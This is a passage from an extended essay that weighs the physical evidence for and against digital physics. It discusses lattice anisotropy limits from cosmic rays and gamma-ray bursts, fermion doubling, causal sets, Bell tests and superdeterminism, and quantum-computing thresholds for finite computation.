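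The theory differs most from standard physics when it is unclear which observer one is. In some cosmological models, the universe is so large that random fluctuations would produce huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, which are short-lived copies of a person's brain with false memories. Suppose there are 10⁹⁰ copies of Bob's brain and one Bob on a planet. Going by numbers alone, Bob should expect to have a copy's bizarre experiences next. Müller argues that the number of copies is irrelevant. A short rule for picking out random brains would almost never produce Bob's particular memories, and a rule that specified those memories would be at least as long as their shortest description. He concludes that Bob should expect his ordinary life to continue, although this step depends on a conjecture that he does not prove.

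Müller now calls the approach algorithmic idealism. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes it as a framework that allows several mathematical versions. Its central hypothesis is that induction still works in exotic cases, such as when someone is duplicated or simulated. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), updated from a journal article, Müller imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate it, and asks whether he will really wake up in the simulation. No outsider could check, because the simulated person would say yes either way. Müller answers with a probability that depends on the information in the patient's state and in the simulation.

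He argues that if the theory's public predictions succeed, we should also trust its private ones. This form of argument is legitimate, and Laudan and Leplin's continental drift example has the same structure. But the main public predictions so far are that the world has simple, computable, probabilistic laws and a simple beginning, which physicists already believed. Standard physics assumes such laws and predicts the same experimental results, so the likelihood ratio between it and algorithmic idealism is close to 1. To gain much credence from experiments, algorithmic idealism would have to predict a public result that standard physics does not.

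## Experiments on grid-like space and on Bell's theorem

Physicists have tested two predictions that some versions of digital physics make and standard physics does not. If space is a regular grid, the behavior of light and other particles should depend slightly on their direction and energy. If a local rule determines everything that happens, correlations between distant measurements should stay within a limit that quantum mechanics predicts they can exceed.

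### Why a regular grid has directions

The mathematician Hermann Weyl pointed out that a square made of small tiles has as many tiles along its diagonal as along each side. If length is just the number of tiles, the diagonal should be as long as the side, but real diagonals are 41 per cent longer.

Shrinking the cells of a square grid doesn't make a particle's top speed the same in every direction. Suppose the particle moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. In 1,000 steps it can travel 1,000 cells along a row. To travel diagonally, it has to split its steps between two directions, so it ends up 500 cells across and 500 up, a distance of only 707 cells. Its top speed is 29 per cent lower on the diagonal, whether the cells are a millimetre wide or as small as the Planck length.

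In *Velocity Polytopes of Periodic Graphs and a No-Go Theorem for Digital Physics* (2011), the mathematician Tobias Fritz extended this argument to every regularly repeating pattern of points and links. He considered a particle that crosses one link at each step and proved that its possible average velocities always form a shape with flat faces and corners. On the square grid this shape is a diamond. If space looked the same in all directions, the velocities would fill a ball.

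A more elaborate pattern can have more corners, and Fritz showed that the differences between directions can be made as small as one likes, though this requires many links in each repeating unit. *Probing Lorentz Invariance Violation at High-Energy Colliders* (2025) reports that an electron's top speed matches the speed of light to within about one part in 10¹⁹. A flat pattern with directional differences that small would need a polygon with about 7 billion corners in place of its diamond.

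This theorem covers only classical particles that hop from point to point. Fritz suspected that something similar holds for quantum particles but left it as an open problem. Waves are largely exempt, because a wave much longer than the cells spreads over many of them at once and can travel at almost the same speed in every direction. Its speed varies more with direction as the wavelength approaches the size of a cell.

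A grid also has a state of rest. According to relativity, light that has a long wavelength for one observer has a short one for another who moves towards its source fast enough. But a grid cannot carry waves much shorter than its cells. The laws of physics would therefore look different to the fast observer, who could use the difference to measure their speed relative to the grid.

### Cosmic rays and light from distant explosions

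Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, worked out what a cubic grid would do to particles. They had in mind a simulation like those that physicists use to calculate the nuclear force, but the results don't depend on anyone having built the grid. When the wavelength of light is much longer than the spacing, their equation for light travelling along an axis of the grid reduces to

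E² ≈ p²c² × (1 − x²/6)

where E is the energy of a photon, p its momentum, c the ordinary speed of light, and x is 2π times the spacing divided by the wavelength. Along the diagonal of a cube, the 6 becomes a 9. For visible light and a spacing of 10⁻²⁷ metres, the correction is about 3 parts in 10⁴¹, which no laboratory could detect. Gamma rays and cosmic rays have far shorter wavelengths.

Beane and colleagues got their best limit on the grid spacing from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Protons with extreme energies lose energy when they collide with the faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe, so few arrive above a certain cutoff. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts this cutoff at around 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts (eV), while Beane and colleagues used a figure about ten times higher. A grid would also set a maximum energy for particles, which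 is lower for larger cells. Since we observe particles up to the cutoff, the spacing can be at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres.

If the spacing were close to that limit, the cutoff would vary with direction, and the most energetic cosmic rays would form a cubic pattern across the sky. Nobody has reported such a pattern. If the spacing were much smaller, the collisions would slow the particles before they reached energies at which the grid mattered, so the pattern would be too faint to see.

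The other main test compares the arrival times of photons with different energies. If a grid slows high-energy light slightly, a high-energy photon will arrive later than a low-energy one that left the same distant explosion at the same time. In 2009 a telescope detected a photon of 31.2 GeV (billion eV) from the gamma-ray burst GRB 090510, whose light had travelled for about 7 billion years. *Minimal-length kinematics of coherent light and a proposed two-color vacuum chronoscopy* (2026) notes that the photon arrived within 0.829 seconds of the burst's low-energy light.

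Physicists usually assume that the relative change in speed equals the photon's energy divided by some very high energy scale, which they try to measure. The natural guess for this scale is the Planck energy, about 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV. With that value, the photon from GRB 090510 should have arrived about 1.2 seconds late. If it left with the rest of the light, the energy scale must be at least 1.4 times the Planck energy.

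A limit based on a single photon is uncertain, because nobody knows exactly when the photon left its source. GRB 221009A, the brightest burst ever recorded, provided far more data in October 2022. Its light had travelled for about 2 billion years. LHAASO, a large observatory in the mountains of Sichuan, China, detected more than 64,000 of its photons with energies between 0.2 and 7 TeV. Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, divided these photons into ten groups by energy and checked whether the brightness rose and fell later in the higher-energy groups. If the scale of the effect were the Planck energy, each additional TeV would have delayed a photon by 5.9 seconds. They found no significant delay, which puts the scale above 1.0 × 10²⁰ GeV, or about eight times the Planck energy.

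Hua, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Lorentz Invariance Violation at High Energies Using LHAASO Observations of GRB221009A*, added LHAASO's photons of up to about 13 TeV. They shifted the arrival times by various amounts and looked for the shift that made the burst's profile sharpest, since a spurious delay should blur it. Their limit is 12 to 17 Planck energies, depending on how cautiously one treats the choice of time intervals. They did not allow for the source emitting photons of different energies at different times.

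*Hierarchical Test of Lorentz Invariance with Gamma-Ray Burst Spectral-Lag Measurements* (2025) combined data from 32 bursts and used a flexible model of delays at the source. The resulting limit was only 4.37 × 10¹⁶ GeV, about 1/280 of the Planck energy, and the delays at the source were the main uncertainty.

All of these limits also assume that the effect grows linearly with energy. The cubic grid of Beane and colleagues has no linear effect. Its correction grows with the square of the energy, so at low energies it changes a photon's speed far less than a linear effect would. If the energy scale of the quadratic effect were the Planck energy, a 1 TeV photon from GRB 221009A would have arrived only 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ seconds late.

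| Test | Growth with energy | High-energy light is | Lower limit, in Planck energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRB 090510, single photon | linear | slower | 1.4 |
| GRB 221009A, Cao and colleagues (2024) | linear | slower | 8 |
| GRB 221009A, Hua and colleagues | linear | slower | 12 to 17 |
| GRB 221009A, Cao and colleagues (2024) | quadratic | slower | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| GRB 221009A, Hua and colleagues | quadratic | slower | about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

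The quadratic limits are the relevant ones for a cubic grid. By the formula above, the result of Cao and colleagues puts the spacing below about 9 × 10⁻²⁸ metres, and the result of Hua and colleagues lowers this limit to about 4 × 10⁻²⁸ metres. Cosmic rays and arrival times, two quite different methods, therefore both exclude cells larger than roughly 10⁻²⁷ metres. The Planck length is still more than ten million times smaller.

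Theories in which high-energy light travels faster than ordinary light face much stronger limits, because such photons would break up on the way. LHAASO has detected photons of up to 3.7 PeV (million billion eV) from Cygnus X-3, a pair of stars about 29,000 light years away. Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3*, concluded from the photons' survival that a linear effect would need a scale of at least 2 million Planck energies, and a quadratic one at least 0.014 Planck energies. An ordinary cubic grid slows high-energy light down, so these limits do not rule it out.

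One recent search did find a hint of an effect. Lamoureux, Carmona and colleagues (2026), in *Lorentz-Invariance Violation with neutrinos from gamma-ray bursts*, compared 164 neutrinos, which are light particles that pass through almost everything, with 746 bursts, looking for neutrinos whose delays matched a linear effect. The best match had a scale of about 1/21 of the Planck energy, and chance alone would produce a match at least as good 3.1 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because their likelihood calculation implies that the data were only about 1.4 times as probable under the best setting as under no effect. Averaging over the other settings would lower the ratio further. The same linear effect in photons would also contradict the LHAASO results by a wide margin.

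### Top speeds and trembling mirrors

The most serious problem for a grid may arise at ordinary energies. A particle's top speed depends partly on its interactions with other particles, and on a grid these interactions would change the top speeds of different particles by different amounts. The physicist John Collins and colleagues calculated in 2004 that the differences would typically be around 1 per cent, even if the grid spacing were as small as the Planck length. The particles' top speeds without interactions would have to cancel these differences to about 17 digits to agree with the limit of one part in 10¹⁹.

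Beane and colleagues answer that their kind of grid avoids the problem. Lattice calculations of the nuclear force treat time as a fourth direction, equivalent to the three directions of space, and this symmetry keeps the speeds equal. But a cellular automaton updates a row of cells step by step, so it treats time differently from space. Its supporters need some other mechanism to keep the speeds equal.

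The Holometer, an experiment at Fermilab, looked for a different sign of Planck-scale structure. *Measurement of Quantum Geometry Using Laser Interferometry* (2013) describes the idea that positions in space might be slightly uncertain, with the uncertainty adding up over distance. Suppose a beam of light moves sideways at random by one Planck length for every Planck length it travels. In 40 metres it takes about 2.5 × 10³⁶ such steps. Random steps mostly cancel, so the total sideways movement grows only with the square root of their number and comes to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres.

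The Holometer looked for a trembling of space itself by sending laser light along the 40-metre arms of two neighbouring interferometers, instruments that compare the lengths of two paths. According to *Planning the Future of U.S. Particle Physics (Snowmass 2013)* (2014), they could detect motions of about 10⁻¹⁸ metres within a millionth of a second. Vibrations and electronic noise would differ between the two instruments, but a trembling of space should affect both together.

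No such shared noise appeared. *Interferometric Constraints on Quantum Geometrical Shear Noise Correlations* (2017) reports the final results from the first version of the instrument, which tightly constrain models in which positions along two perpendicular directions cannot both be exact. The results are little evidence for or against automaton theories. The cells of a rigid grid do not fluctuate in position, so an automaton theory, like standard physics, predicted no signal, and the likelihood ratio between the two is about 1.

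### Particles of one handedness

The physicist David Tong has argued that some particles cannot be represented on a grid, and he concluded in *Is Quantum Reality Analog after All?* that the physical world is continuous. A particle is left-handed or right-handed depending on how it spins relative to its direction of motion, and the weak nuclear force acts only on left-handed matter particles. A theory that treats the two kinds differently is called chiral. According to Scientific American's summary of Tong's argument, certain asymmetries in particle physics cannot be made discrete, so a computer could never fully simulate the world.

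The difficulty is easiest to see in one dimension, where left-moving and right-moving particles take the place of left-handed and right-handed ones. On a graph of energy against momentum, a massless right-moving particle corresponds to a point where the curve rises through zero, and a left-moving one to a point where it falls through zero. Waves that differ only between the grid points are the same wave on the grid, so the curve repeats at regular intervals of momentum. A smooth curve that returns to its starting height must fall through zero as often as it rises through it, so every right-moving particle comes with an unwanted left-moving partner.

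Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that the same thing happens in three dimensions under broad conditions. This is known as the fermion doubling problem. Fermions are the class of particles that includes electrons and quarks. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* (2024), a response to Tong's lecture, Aaronson called the problem a new twist on an argument he otherwise found tired.

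The problem was already weak evidence about nature, because failing to find a method doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers have since found ways around the theorem's conditions. One is to add a dimension and confine the particles to one edge of it, with their partners on the opposite edge. *Gauge field flow for chiral gauge theories on a disk boundary* (2026) describes a version on a disk, which has only one edge, so a single particle of one handedness can exist on a finite lattice. In *Chiral Lattice Gauge Theories from Symmetry Disentanglers* (2026), Thorngren, Preskill and Fidkowski gave an exactly solvable lattice model of a chiral theory in one dimension of space. They argued that a related method works for one of the Standard Model's symmetries.

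In the autumn of 2026, *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026) presented a lattice definition of a class of chiral theories that includes the full Standard Model. *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) credits the physicist Craig with overcoming the remaining difficulties, and discusses extending the construction to curved spaces, which matters because the real world has gravity. A third approach, in *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions* (2026), puts the force fields on a finite lattice but leaves the matter particles continuous, so it would not satisfy a supporter of digital physics.

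Tong's argument is therefore much weaker now. Suppose someone used to think there was a 30 per cent chance that no lattice could accommodate the Standard Model. They should have multiplied the odds of every grid theory by 0.7, and can now remove that factor. They should not raise the odds any further, because these lattices are not digital. The fields at each point can take a continuous range of values, and the theories are quantum, with continuous amplitudes.

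### Discreteness without a grid

Space-time can be discrete without having preferred directions if its points are scattered at random. This is the basis of causal set theory, which Luca Bombelli, Joohan Lee, David Meyer and Rafael Sorkin proposed in 1987. In this theory, space-time consists of separate points, related only by which ones can influence which others. The number of points in a region gives its volume, with on average one point per Planck-sized unit of space-time.

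In a diagram with space running across the page and time running up it, switching to a moving observer's viewpoint stretches the picture along one diagonal and shrinks it along the other by the same factor. This visibly distorts a regular grid but leaves the area of every region unchanged. The statistics of a random scattering depend only on area, so they are the same for every observer, as relativity requires. For example, if a region has an average of 5 points, the chance of finding it empty is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, for every observer. Bombelli, Joe Henson and Sorkin later proved that no rule can use the scattered points to pick out a preferred state of motion.

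Causal sets therefore avoid the limits on directions and arrival times that constrain grids. Sorkin also used them to predict that empty space should have a small energy. He argued that this energy would arise because the number of points in a region varies at random by about its square root. For the observable universe, with about 10²⁴⁰ points in its history, the predicted size was about 10⁻¹²⁰ in Planck units. In 1998 astronomers found that empty space has an energy of roughly this size. The prediction was approximate and depended on further assumptions, but it deserves some credit because Sorkin made it before the energy was measured.

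This kind of discreteness does little to support the idea that the universe is a cellular automaton. In relativity, the points one Planck unit away from a given point lie along a curve that extends without limit, so a scattered point has infinitely many nearest neighbours. A cellular automaton's update rule needs a short list of neighbours, so it is hard to see how a causal set could also be a cellular automaton.

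The tests count most strongly against a classical automaton at ordinary scales, because existing experiments should have detected its cells. If we allow a 2 per cent chance that its rule somehow hides the grid, the likelihood ratio against continuum quantum mechanics is about 1/50. The arrival times count against a deterministic automaton at the Planck scale only if it would have produced a linear effect. Someone who gave that a chance of 1/4 should multiply the automaton's odds by 3/4. The agreement between top speeds is stronger evidence against it. If there is one chance in ten that an unknown mechanism keeps those speeds in agreement, the ratio is 1/10. But someone who has already divided the prior by 7 to 20 because a grid breaks Lorentz invariance should not apply this factor of 1/10 as well, because it comes from the same experiments. Finite quantum theory does not require a grid,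 so these tests leave its odds unchanged.

### Bell's theorem

Bell's theorem is a second problem for a deterministic automaton, whatever the size or arrangement of its cells. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that local theories with hidden states cannot reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. The version that John Clauser and three colleagues published in 1969 is the easiest to test.

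A source sends one photon of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob. Each of them has a calcite crystal, sets it to one of two angles, and writes down +1 or −1 according to which path the photon takes. Let A and A′ be the results Alice would get at her two angles, and B and B′ the results Bob would get at his. In a deterministic local theory, the hidden state of the photons fixes all four numbers, and Alice's choice of angle cannot affect Bob's result if no signal has time to reach him. Now consider

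A×B + A×B′ + A′×B − A′×B′ = A×(B + B′) + A′×(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs, which physicists call S, must lie between −2 and +2.

Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value. For a suitable entangled pair, the average product of the results is cos 2(a − b), where a and b are the angles of the two crystals. If Alice chooses between 0 and 45 degrees, and Bob between 22.5 and −22.5, the first three pairs of angles differ by 22.5 degrees, so each gives an average of cos 45°, or about 0.707. The last pair differs by 67.5 degrees and gives about −0.707, which the formula subtracts. The total is 4 × cos 45°, or 2√2, about 2.83.

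We can also treat this as a game. Alice and Bob win a round if their results agree when they use one of the first three pairs of angles, or differ when they use the last pair. Any four numbers fixed by a hidden state make them lose for at least one of the four pairs, so under a local theory they win at most 75 per cent of rounds. Quantum mechanics allows them to win 85.4 per cent.

### What the tests found

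Early tests of Bell's theorem had loopholes. In some, the detectors missed most of the photons, and the ones they caught might not have been typical. In others, a signal could have travelled from one side of the experiment to the other in time to affect the result.

Ronald Hanson's group at Delft University of Technology closed both loopholes in a single experiment in 2015. They used two electrons, each trapped in a diamond, 1.3 kilometres apart. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the two photons met at a station between the diamonds. When detectors there registered the right combination, the electrons had become entangled with each other. Random number generators chose the measurements, and both sides finished within 3.7 microseconds, less than the 4.3 microseconds light needs to travel between them. Every attempt gave a result, so missing results could not have skewed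 the outcome.

In 220 hours the group completed only 245 rounds and measured S = 2.42 ± 0.20. The stand-ins for Alice and Bob won 196 rounds, or 80 per cent. That result is only about six times as probable if the true win rate is 80 per cent as it is if the rate is 75 per cent, so the experiment's design was more impressive than the amount of evidence it produced.

In 2023 a group at ETH Zurich used two superconducting circuits connected by a 30-metre cooled tube and found S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033 over more than a million rounds. This is further below the quantum maximum, because the entanglement was imperfect, but the likelihood ratio against the best local theory is still more than 10¹⁰⁰. That ratio overstates the evidence, since the chance of an undiscovered error shared by all the experiments is far greater than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The remaining doubt is about the theorem's assumptions.

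Bell's theorem relies on an easily missed assumption called measurement independence, which is that the choice of what to measure is uncorrelated with the hidden state. Alice and Bob can each use only one angle per round, so they never measure all four products in the same round. They have to estimate each average from the rounds in which they happened to choose that pair of angles. This works only if the hidden states in those rounds are typical of all the rounds.

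A small correlation between the hidden state and the choice of angles is enough to avoid the limit. If the choices are independent, the pair of angles for which a hidden state loses comes up 25 per cent of the time. If it came up only 14.6 per cent of the time, a local deterministic theory would reproduce the quantum result exactly.

In 2018, Dominik Rauch and colleagues tried to make such a correlation implausible by using light from quasars, the extremely bright centres of young galaxies, to set the angles for measurements on entangled photons. They collected the light at two telescopes on the island of La Palma, and the colour of each arriving photon set the angle on that side in real time. The light from one quasar had left it 7.8 billion years earlier, and the light from the other 12.2 billion. The results exceeded the limit for local theories by 9.3 standard deviations.

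This test assumed that the detected photons were a fair sample. If they were, anything that correlated the choices with the hidden states must have acted at least 7.8 billion years ago. That excludes 96 per cent of the region of space and time from which an influence could have reached the experiment.

### What an automaton has to give up

A deterministic automaton with a local rule must therefore violate measurement independence. Its supporters could give up locality instead. Wolfram, for example, has suggested that long threads might connect distant cells. But an influence along such a thread would have to travel faster than light, and observers moving relative to each other would disagree about which measurement came first. The automaton would then need a preferred state of rest, which no experiment has found.

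Gerard 't Hooft chose superdeterminism, which gives up measurement independence. His 2016 book, *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, sets out the theory. The theory's simplest model is a wheel with three positions that advances by one position at every tick. The wheel is deterministic, but we can describe it using quantum mechanics. A state with a definite energy is a combination of the three positions that changes only by a fixed rotation of its amplitudes at each tick. After three ticks the wheel is back where it started, so the rotation must be 0, 1/3 or 2/3 of a full turn. This gives three equally spaced energies. With more positions, the energies come to resemble those of light at a single frequency.

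The states of definite energy are superpositions, but the wheel is always in exactly one position. 't Hooft believes that the universe, too, is always in one of its real states, which he calls ontological, and that its rule turns each ontological state into another. In his view, physicists use superpositions as tools because they don't know the ontological states, and the probabilities of quantum mechanics reflect this ignorance.

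't Hooft's case against measurement independence starts from determinism. In a deterministic universe, Alice could have chosen a different angle only if the past had been different too, all the way back to the beginning. To ask what her photon would have done at another angle is then to ask about another universe, in which the photon might have had a different hidden state. 't Hooft proposes to replace the assumption of free choice with a weaker requirement, that a theory should give the outcome for any initial state we specify.

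He also argues that the necessary correlation is less strange than it sounds. Suppose each photon has a hidden polarisation at an angle λ and takes the first path if λ is within 45 degrees of the crystal's axis. If the probability of each λ is proportional to

|sin(4λ − 2a − 2b)|

then the average product of the results is exactly cos 2(a − b), as in quantum mechanics. Averaged over all of Bob's possible angles, every λ is equally likely whatever angle Alice chooses. Someone who compared the hidden polarisation with Alice's choices alone would find no correlation, because it appears only when all three angles are considered together.

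The usual objection is that such correlations would undermine every experiment. In a medical trial, researchers toss a coin for each patient to decide who gets the drug. If the coin tosses could be correlated with the patients' hidden state of health, a useless drug might appear to work because it went to people who were about to recover anyway. Clauser and two colleagues made a similar point in 1976 about experiments on smoking and cancer. Scientists always assume that there are no such correlations, and critics say superdeterminists have no right to make an exception for photons.

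't Hooft replies that the correlations are not a conspiracy, because they follow from the rule that ontological states always evolve into ontological states. In quantum field theory, distant places in empty space are already correlated, so he sees no reason to assume that Alice, Bob and the photons are independent. Hossenfelder and Palmer, who defended superdeterminism in 2020, add that the correlations should matter only where quantum effects do. In a medical trial, the theory would predict, as ordinary quantum mechanics does, that coin tosses have nothing to do with recovery.

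This is a good answer if the theory reproduces quantum mechanics, but so far that is mostly a hope. The models that 't Hooft has fully worked out describe particles that do not interact. Nobody has shown that a local automaton that starts from an arbitrary pattern would develop the right correlations. To reach S = 2.83, the choices of angle and the hidden states must share about 0.046 bits of information per round, or 46,000 bits over a million rounds. The probability that an arbitrary starting pattern would contain this shared information by luck is about 2⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰, so the rule or a special initial state would have to guarantee it.

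't Hooft's weaker requirement makes the problem worse, because a theory that has to work for any initial state cannot rely on a special one. In the quasar experiment, the two choices and the photons depended on very different parts of the early universe, and in a typical random pattern those parts would be uncorrelated. He can answer that the universe is in a state close to the quantum vacuum rather than in a typical pattern, but he would then have to explain why an automaton would be in such a state.

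The quasar experiment is evidence against superdeterministic theories with a recent mechanism, but not much evidence against 't Hooft's, because its correlations go back to the beginning of the universe. Someone who divided their credence in superdeterminism equally between recent and ancient mechanisms should reduce that credence by about half. 't Hooft's theory is meant to agree with quantum mechanics wherever anyone can check, apart from a prediction about how well quantum computers can factor large numbers.

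Bell tests therefore count against both kinds of classical automaton, whatever the size of their cells. They rule out local automata without the special correlations as firmly as any hypothesis in physics has been ruled out. Automata that guarantee the correlations predict the same results as quantum mechanics, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio for automata as a whole is then roughly the share of credence that someone would have given to this second group before seeing the results. Someone who sympathises with 't Hooft might say 1/5, and someone convinced by the medical trial argument might say 1/100. An intermediate value of 1/20 would reduce a credence of 0.5 to just under 0.05.

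Continuum quantum mechanics and finite quantum theory both predicted these results, so the results don't count against either. Quantum theory with discrete amplitudes also predicts 2.83, apart from a rounding error, if the amplitudes are spaced finely enough. Bell's theorem is an argument against a classical universe, so it counts against only those digital universes that are classical.

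## Quantum computers as a test of finite computation

Bell tests use two entangled particles, while a quantum computer entangles many more. A classical description of its state is a list of amplitudes that doubles in length with each added qubit, so even a universe full of classical cells could be too small to store it. Simulators often use 8 bytes per amplitude. At that size, the list for 35 qubits takes about 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two large graphics processors, and the list for 70 qubits takes about 9 × 10²¹ bytes.

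Measuring the qubits yields only one string, so a long list of amplitudes is useful only if the machine can make the wrong answers cancel. Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, does this to find the factors of a number. For example, dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, repeating every 4 steps. Raising 2 to half that cycle length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For a 600-digit number, the cycle would be far too long for anyone to list. A quantum computer puts all the exponents into one superposition, and interference cancels nearly every result that doesn't help reveal the cycle's length. Anyone can then check the answer by multiplying the factors.

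If the universe is a classical automaton, its cells have to produce these answers somehow.

### Machines with Planck-sized parts

In *Quantum Gravity as a Dissipative Deterministic System* (1999), 't Hooft treated quantum computers as a serious objection to his own theory. If the theory is right, a classical machine must be able to imitate a quantum computer. He therefore predicted that nobody will ever build a quantum computer that factors a large number faster, and in less space, than a classical machine could if its parts were as small and fast as the Planck scale allows. He was less confident of a stronger version, which gives each part of the classical machine at least one Planck area instead of one Planck volume. He expected decoherence, the leakage of information from qubits into their surroundings, to be a permanent obstacle.

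This prediction rules out less than it seems to. The number field sieve, the best known classical method of factoring, takes roughly 2¹¹⁷ steps to factor a 2,048-bit number, the size that protects much internet traffic. A cubic metre of Planck-sized parts could perform about 2⁴⁹⁰ steps every second, so a quantum computer could break that encryption without contradicting 't Hooft. By the standard formula for the sieve, a number would need some 70,000 or 80,000 bits before a room-sized classical machine of Planck-sized parts was too slow to factor it. 't Hooft's own example was numbers with millions of digits, which would take more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps unless mathematicians find a faster method.

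Katz and Kotler (2026), in *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation*, worked out how many qubits it would take to exceed what Planck-sized cells can do. They picture a computer as a grid of parts a distance l apart, each performing one operation per time step τ. The number of operations per unit of volume and time, which they call the computational rate density, is then 1/(l³τ). We may not know the time step of a hidden machine, but no signal can cross from one part to the next faster than light, so τ is at least l/c. If the machine has performed N operations in a volume V and a time T, then

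l ≤ (V × c × T / N)^(1/4)

A modern graphics processor has a volume of 744 cubic millimetres and performs 3,352 trillion operations a second. The formula implies that its parts are at most half a millimetre apart. This limit is correct but not very informative, because transistors in such chips are about 50 nanometres apart.

The whole argument depends on Katz and Kotler's assumption that a working computer with n logical qubits performs the equivalent of at least 2ⁿ classical operations. They count logical qubits, which are protected against errors, because errors can make a calculation much easier to imitate. A laboratory of 1,000 cubic metres running for a year covers about 2³⁵ times as much space and time as one cubic metre over one second. Planck-sized cells could therefore perform about 2⁵²⁵ operations in it, and a computer with more than 525 logical qubits would exceed that number.

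Cells outside the laboratory might also contribute to the computation, but only those in its past light cone, the region of space and time from which a signal could have reached it by now. If Planck-sized cells have filled this region since the Big Bang, they have performed about 6 × 10²⁴² operations, which raises the threshold to 806 qubits. This is only 281 more than for the laboratory alone, because each additional qubit doubles the number of operations needed.

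Communication could also count as computation. In a fully connected laboratory, every operation receives direct input from all earlier ones, and each connection counts as an operation. Ten operations have 45 connections, and N operations have about N²/2 when N is large. This doubles the threshold to 1,050. Applying the same rule to the whole past light cone gives the highest threshold.

| What the cells can draw on | Logical qubits needed to exceed it |
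|---|---|
| A large laboratory for a year | 525 |
| Everything in its past light cone | 806 |
| A fully connected laboratory | 1,050 |
| A fully connected universe | 1,609 |

The two highest thresholds rest on assumptions that favour the automaton. In Zuse's and Fredkin's models, each cell is connected only to its neighbours, and allowing eight inputs per operation raises the laboratory's threshold only from 525 to 528. Even 806 is hard to take literally, because cells in distant galaxies would have had to work on a factoring problem before anyone chose the number to factor.

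A supporter of digital physics could also propose smaller cells. If they were a thousand times smaller than the Planck length, the laboratory could perform 10¹² times as many operations, but 40 more qubits would offset that increase. *The paleoclassical interpretation of quantum theory* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for theories with a limited number of classical variables. It predicts that a large enough quantum computer will fail to deliver an exponential speedup, even if it can use the classical resources of the whole observable universe.

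The assumption of 2ⁿ operations is the weak point, because that is how many the obvious method of simulation needs, and other methods may need fewer. Katz and Kotler accept that classical algorithms can factor numbers in far fewer steps, but reply that a rival theory would have to explain more than the final answer. Engineers also test a quantum computer's memory, gates and the separate stages of its algorithm, and the cells would have to reproduce those results too.

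This seems a good answer to the objection based on the number field sieve, because a universe that ran the sieve whenever someone ran Shor's algorithm would need a rule for recognising what the machine was for. But it doesn't rule out a fast classical method for simulating quantum circuits in general. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, so the possibility deserves a small but nonzero credence.

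### Palmer's rational quantum mechanics

A theory with discrete amplitudes could fail much earlier. Palmer (2026), in *Rational Quantum Mechanics*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, keeps the Schrödinger equation, the standard law for how amplitudes change. However, he allows a qubit to have a definite state only where

probability of an outcome = m/L and phase = n/L of a full turn

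Here L is a very large whole number, and m and n are whole numbers from 0 to L. A complex amplitude has a size and an angle, and the angle is called the phase. If L were 16, an outcome could have a probability of 12/16 or 13/16 but nothing in between.

A qubit is then equivalent to a string of L bits. If L were 16, a photon with a 3/4 probability of taking the first path would have twelve 1s and four −1s in its string. Moving bits from one end of the string to the other changes the phase. One of the bits is the result a measurement will give, but we don't know which. The theory is therefore deterministic, and its probabilities come from our ignorance.

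If each qubit is a string of L bits, N entangled qubits contain N × L bits. Quantum mechanics describes the same qubits with 2^(N+1) − 2 independent numbers. With L = 16, five qubits have 80 bits for 62 numbers, enough for at least one bit each, but six qubits have only 96 bits for 126 numbers. The number of bits grows in proportion to N, while the number of independent numbers roughly doubles with each added qubit, so any finite L limits how many qubits can have at least one bit per number. For large L this limit is about log₂ L, so doubling L raises it by only about one qubit.

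Palmer uses gravity to estimate L. Penrose and the physicist Lajos Diósi separately proposed that a mass in a superposition of two places collapses into one of them after a time ħ/E. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is the energy it would take to pull the two copies of the mass apart against their gravity. In Palmer's theory a measurement removes one bit per Planck time until a single bit is left, so it takes about L Planck times. Setting the two times equal gives

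L = Planck energy / E

The Planck energy is about 2 × 10⁹ joules. For an electron in a quantum dot, a speck of semiconductor, E is between 10⁻⁶¹ and 10⁻⁵⁵ joules, depending on whether one uses the size of the electron or of the region where it might be found. L is then between 10⁶⁴ and 10⁷⁰, and the limit is a little over 200 qubits. Palmer gets about 300 for photons and 400 for trapped ions. (His L for ions is 10¹⁰⁹, which is closer to 2³⁶² than to the 2⁴⁰⁰ he gives, but this hardly affects the prediction.) For the most extreme case he can think of, a photon with the longest wavelength the age of the universe permits, superposed over one Planck length, the limit is about 1,000.

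He therefore predicts that quantum computers will never factor a 2,048-bit number unless classical computers can too. As a machine approaches the qubit limit, its output should become steadily noisier, however well engineers shield it, because each number in the quantum description has fewer bits. Each has 32 bits five qubits below the limit but only two bits one qubit below it. He thinks quantum computers could test this within five years.

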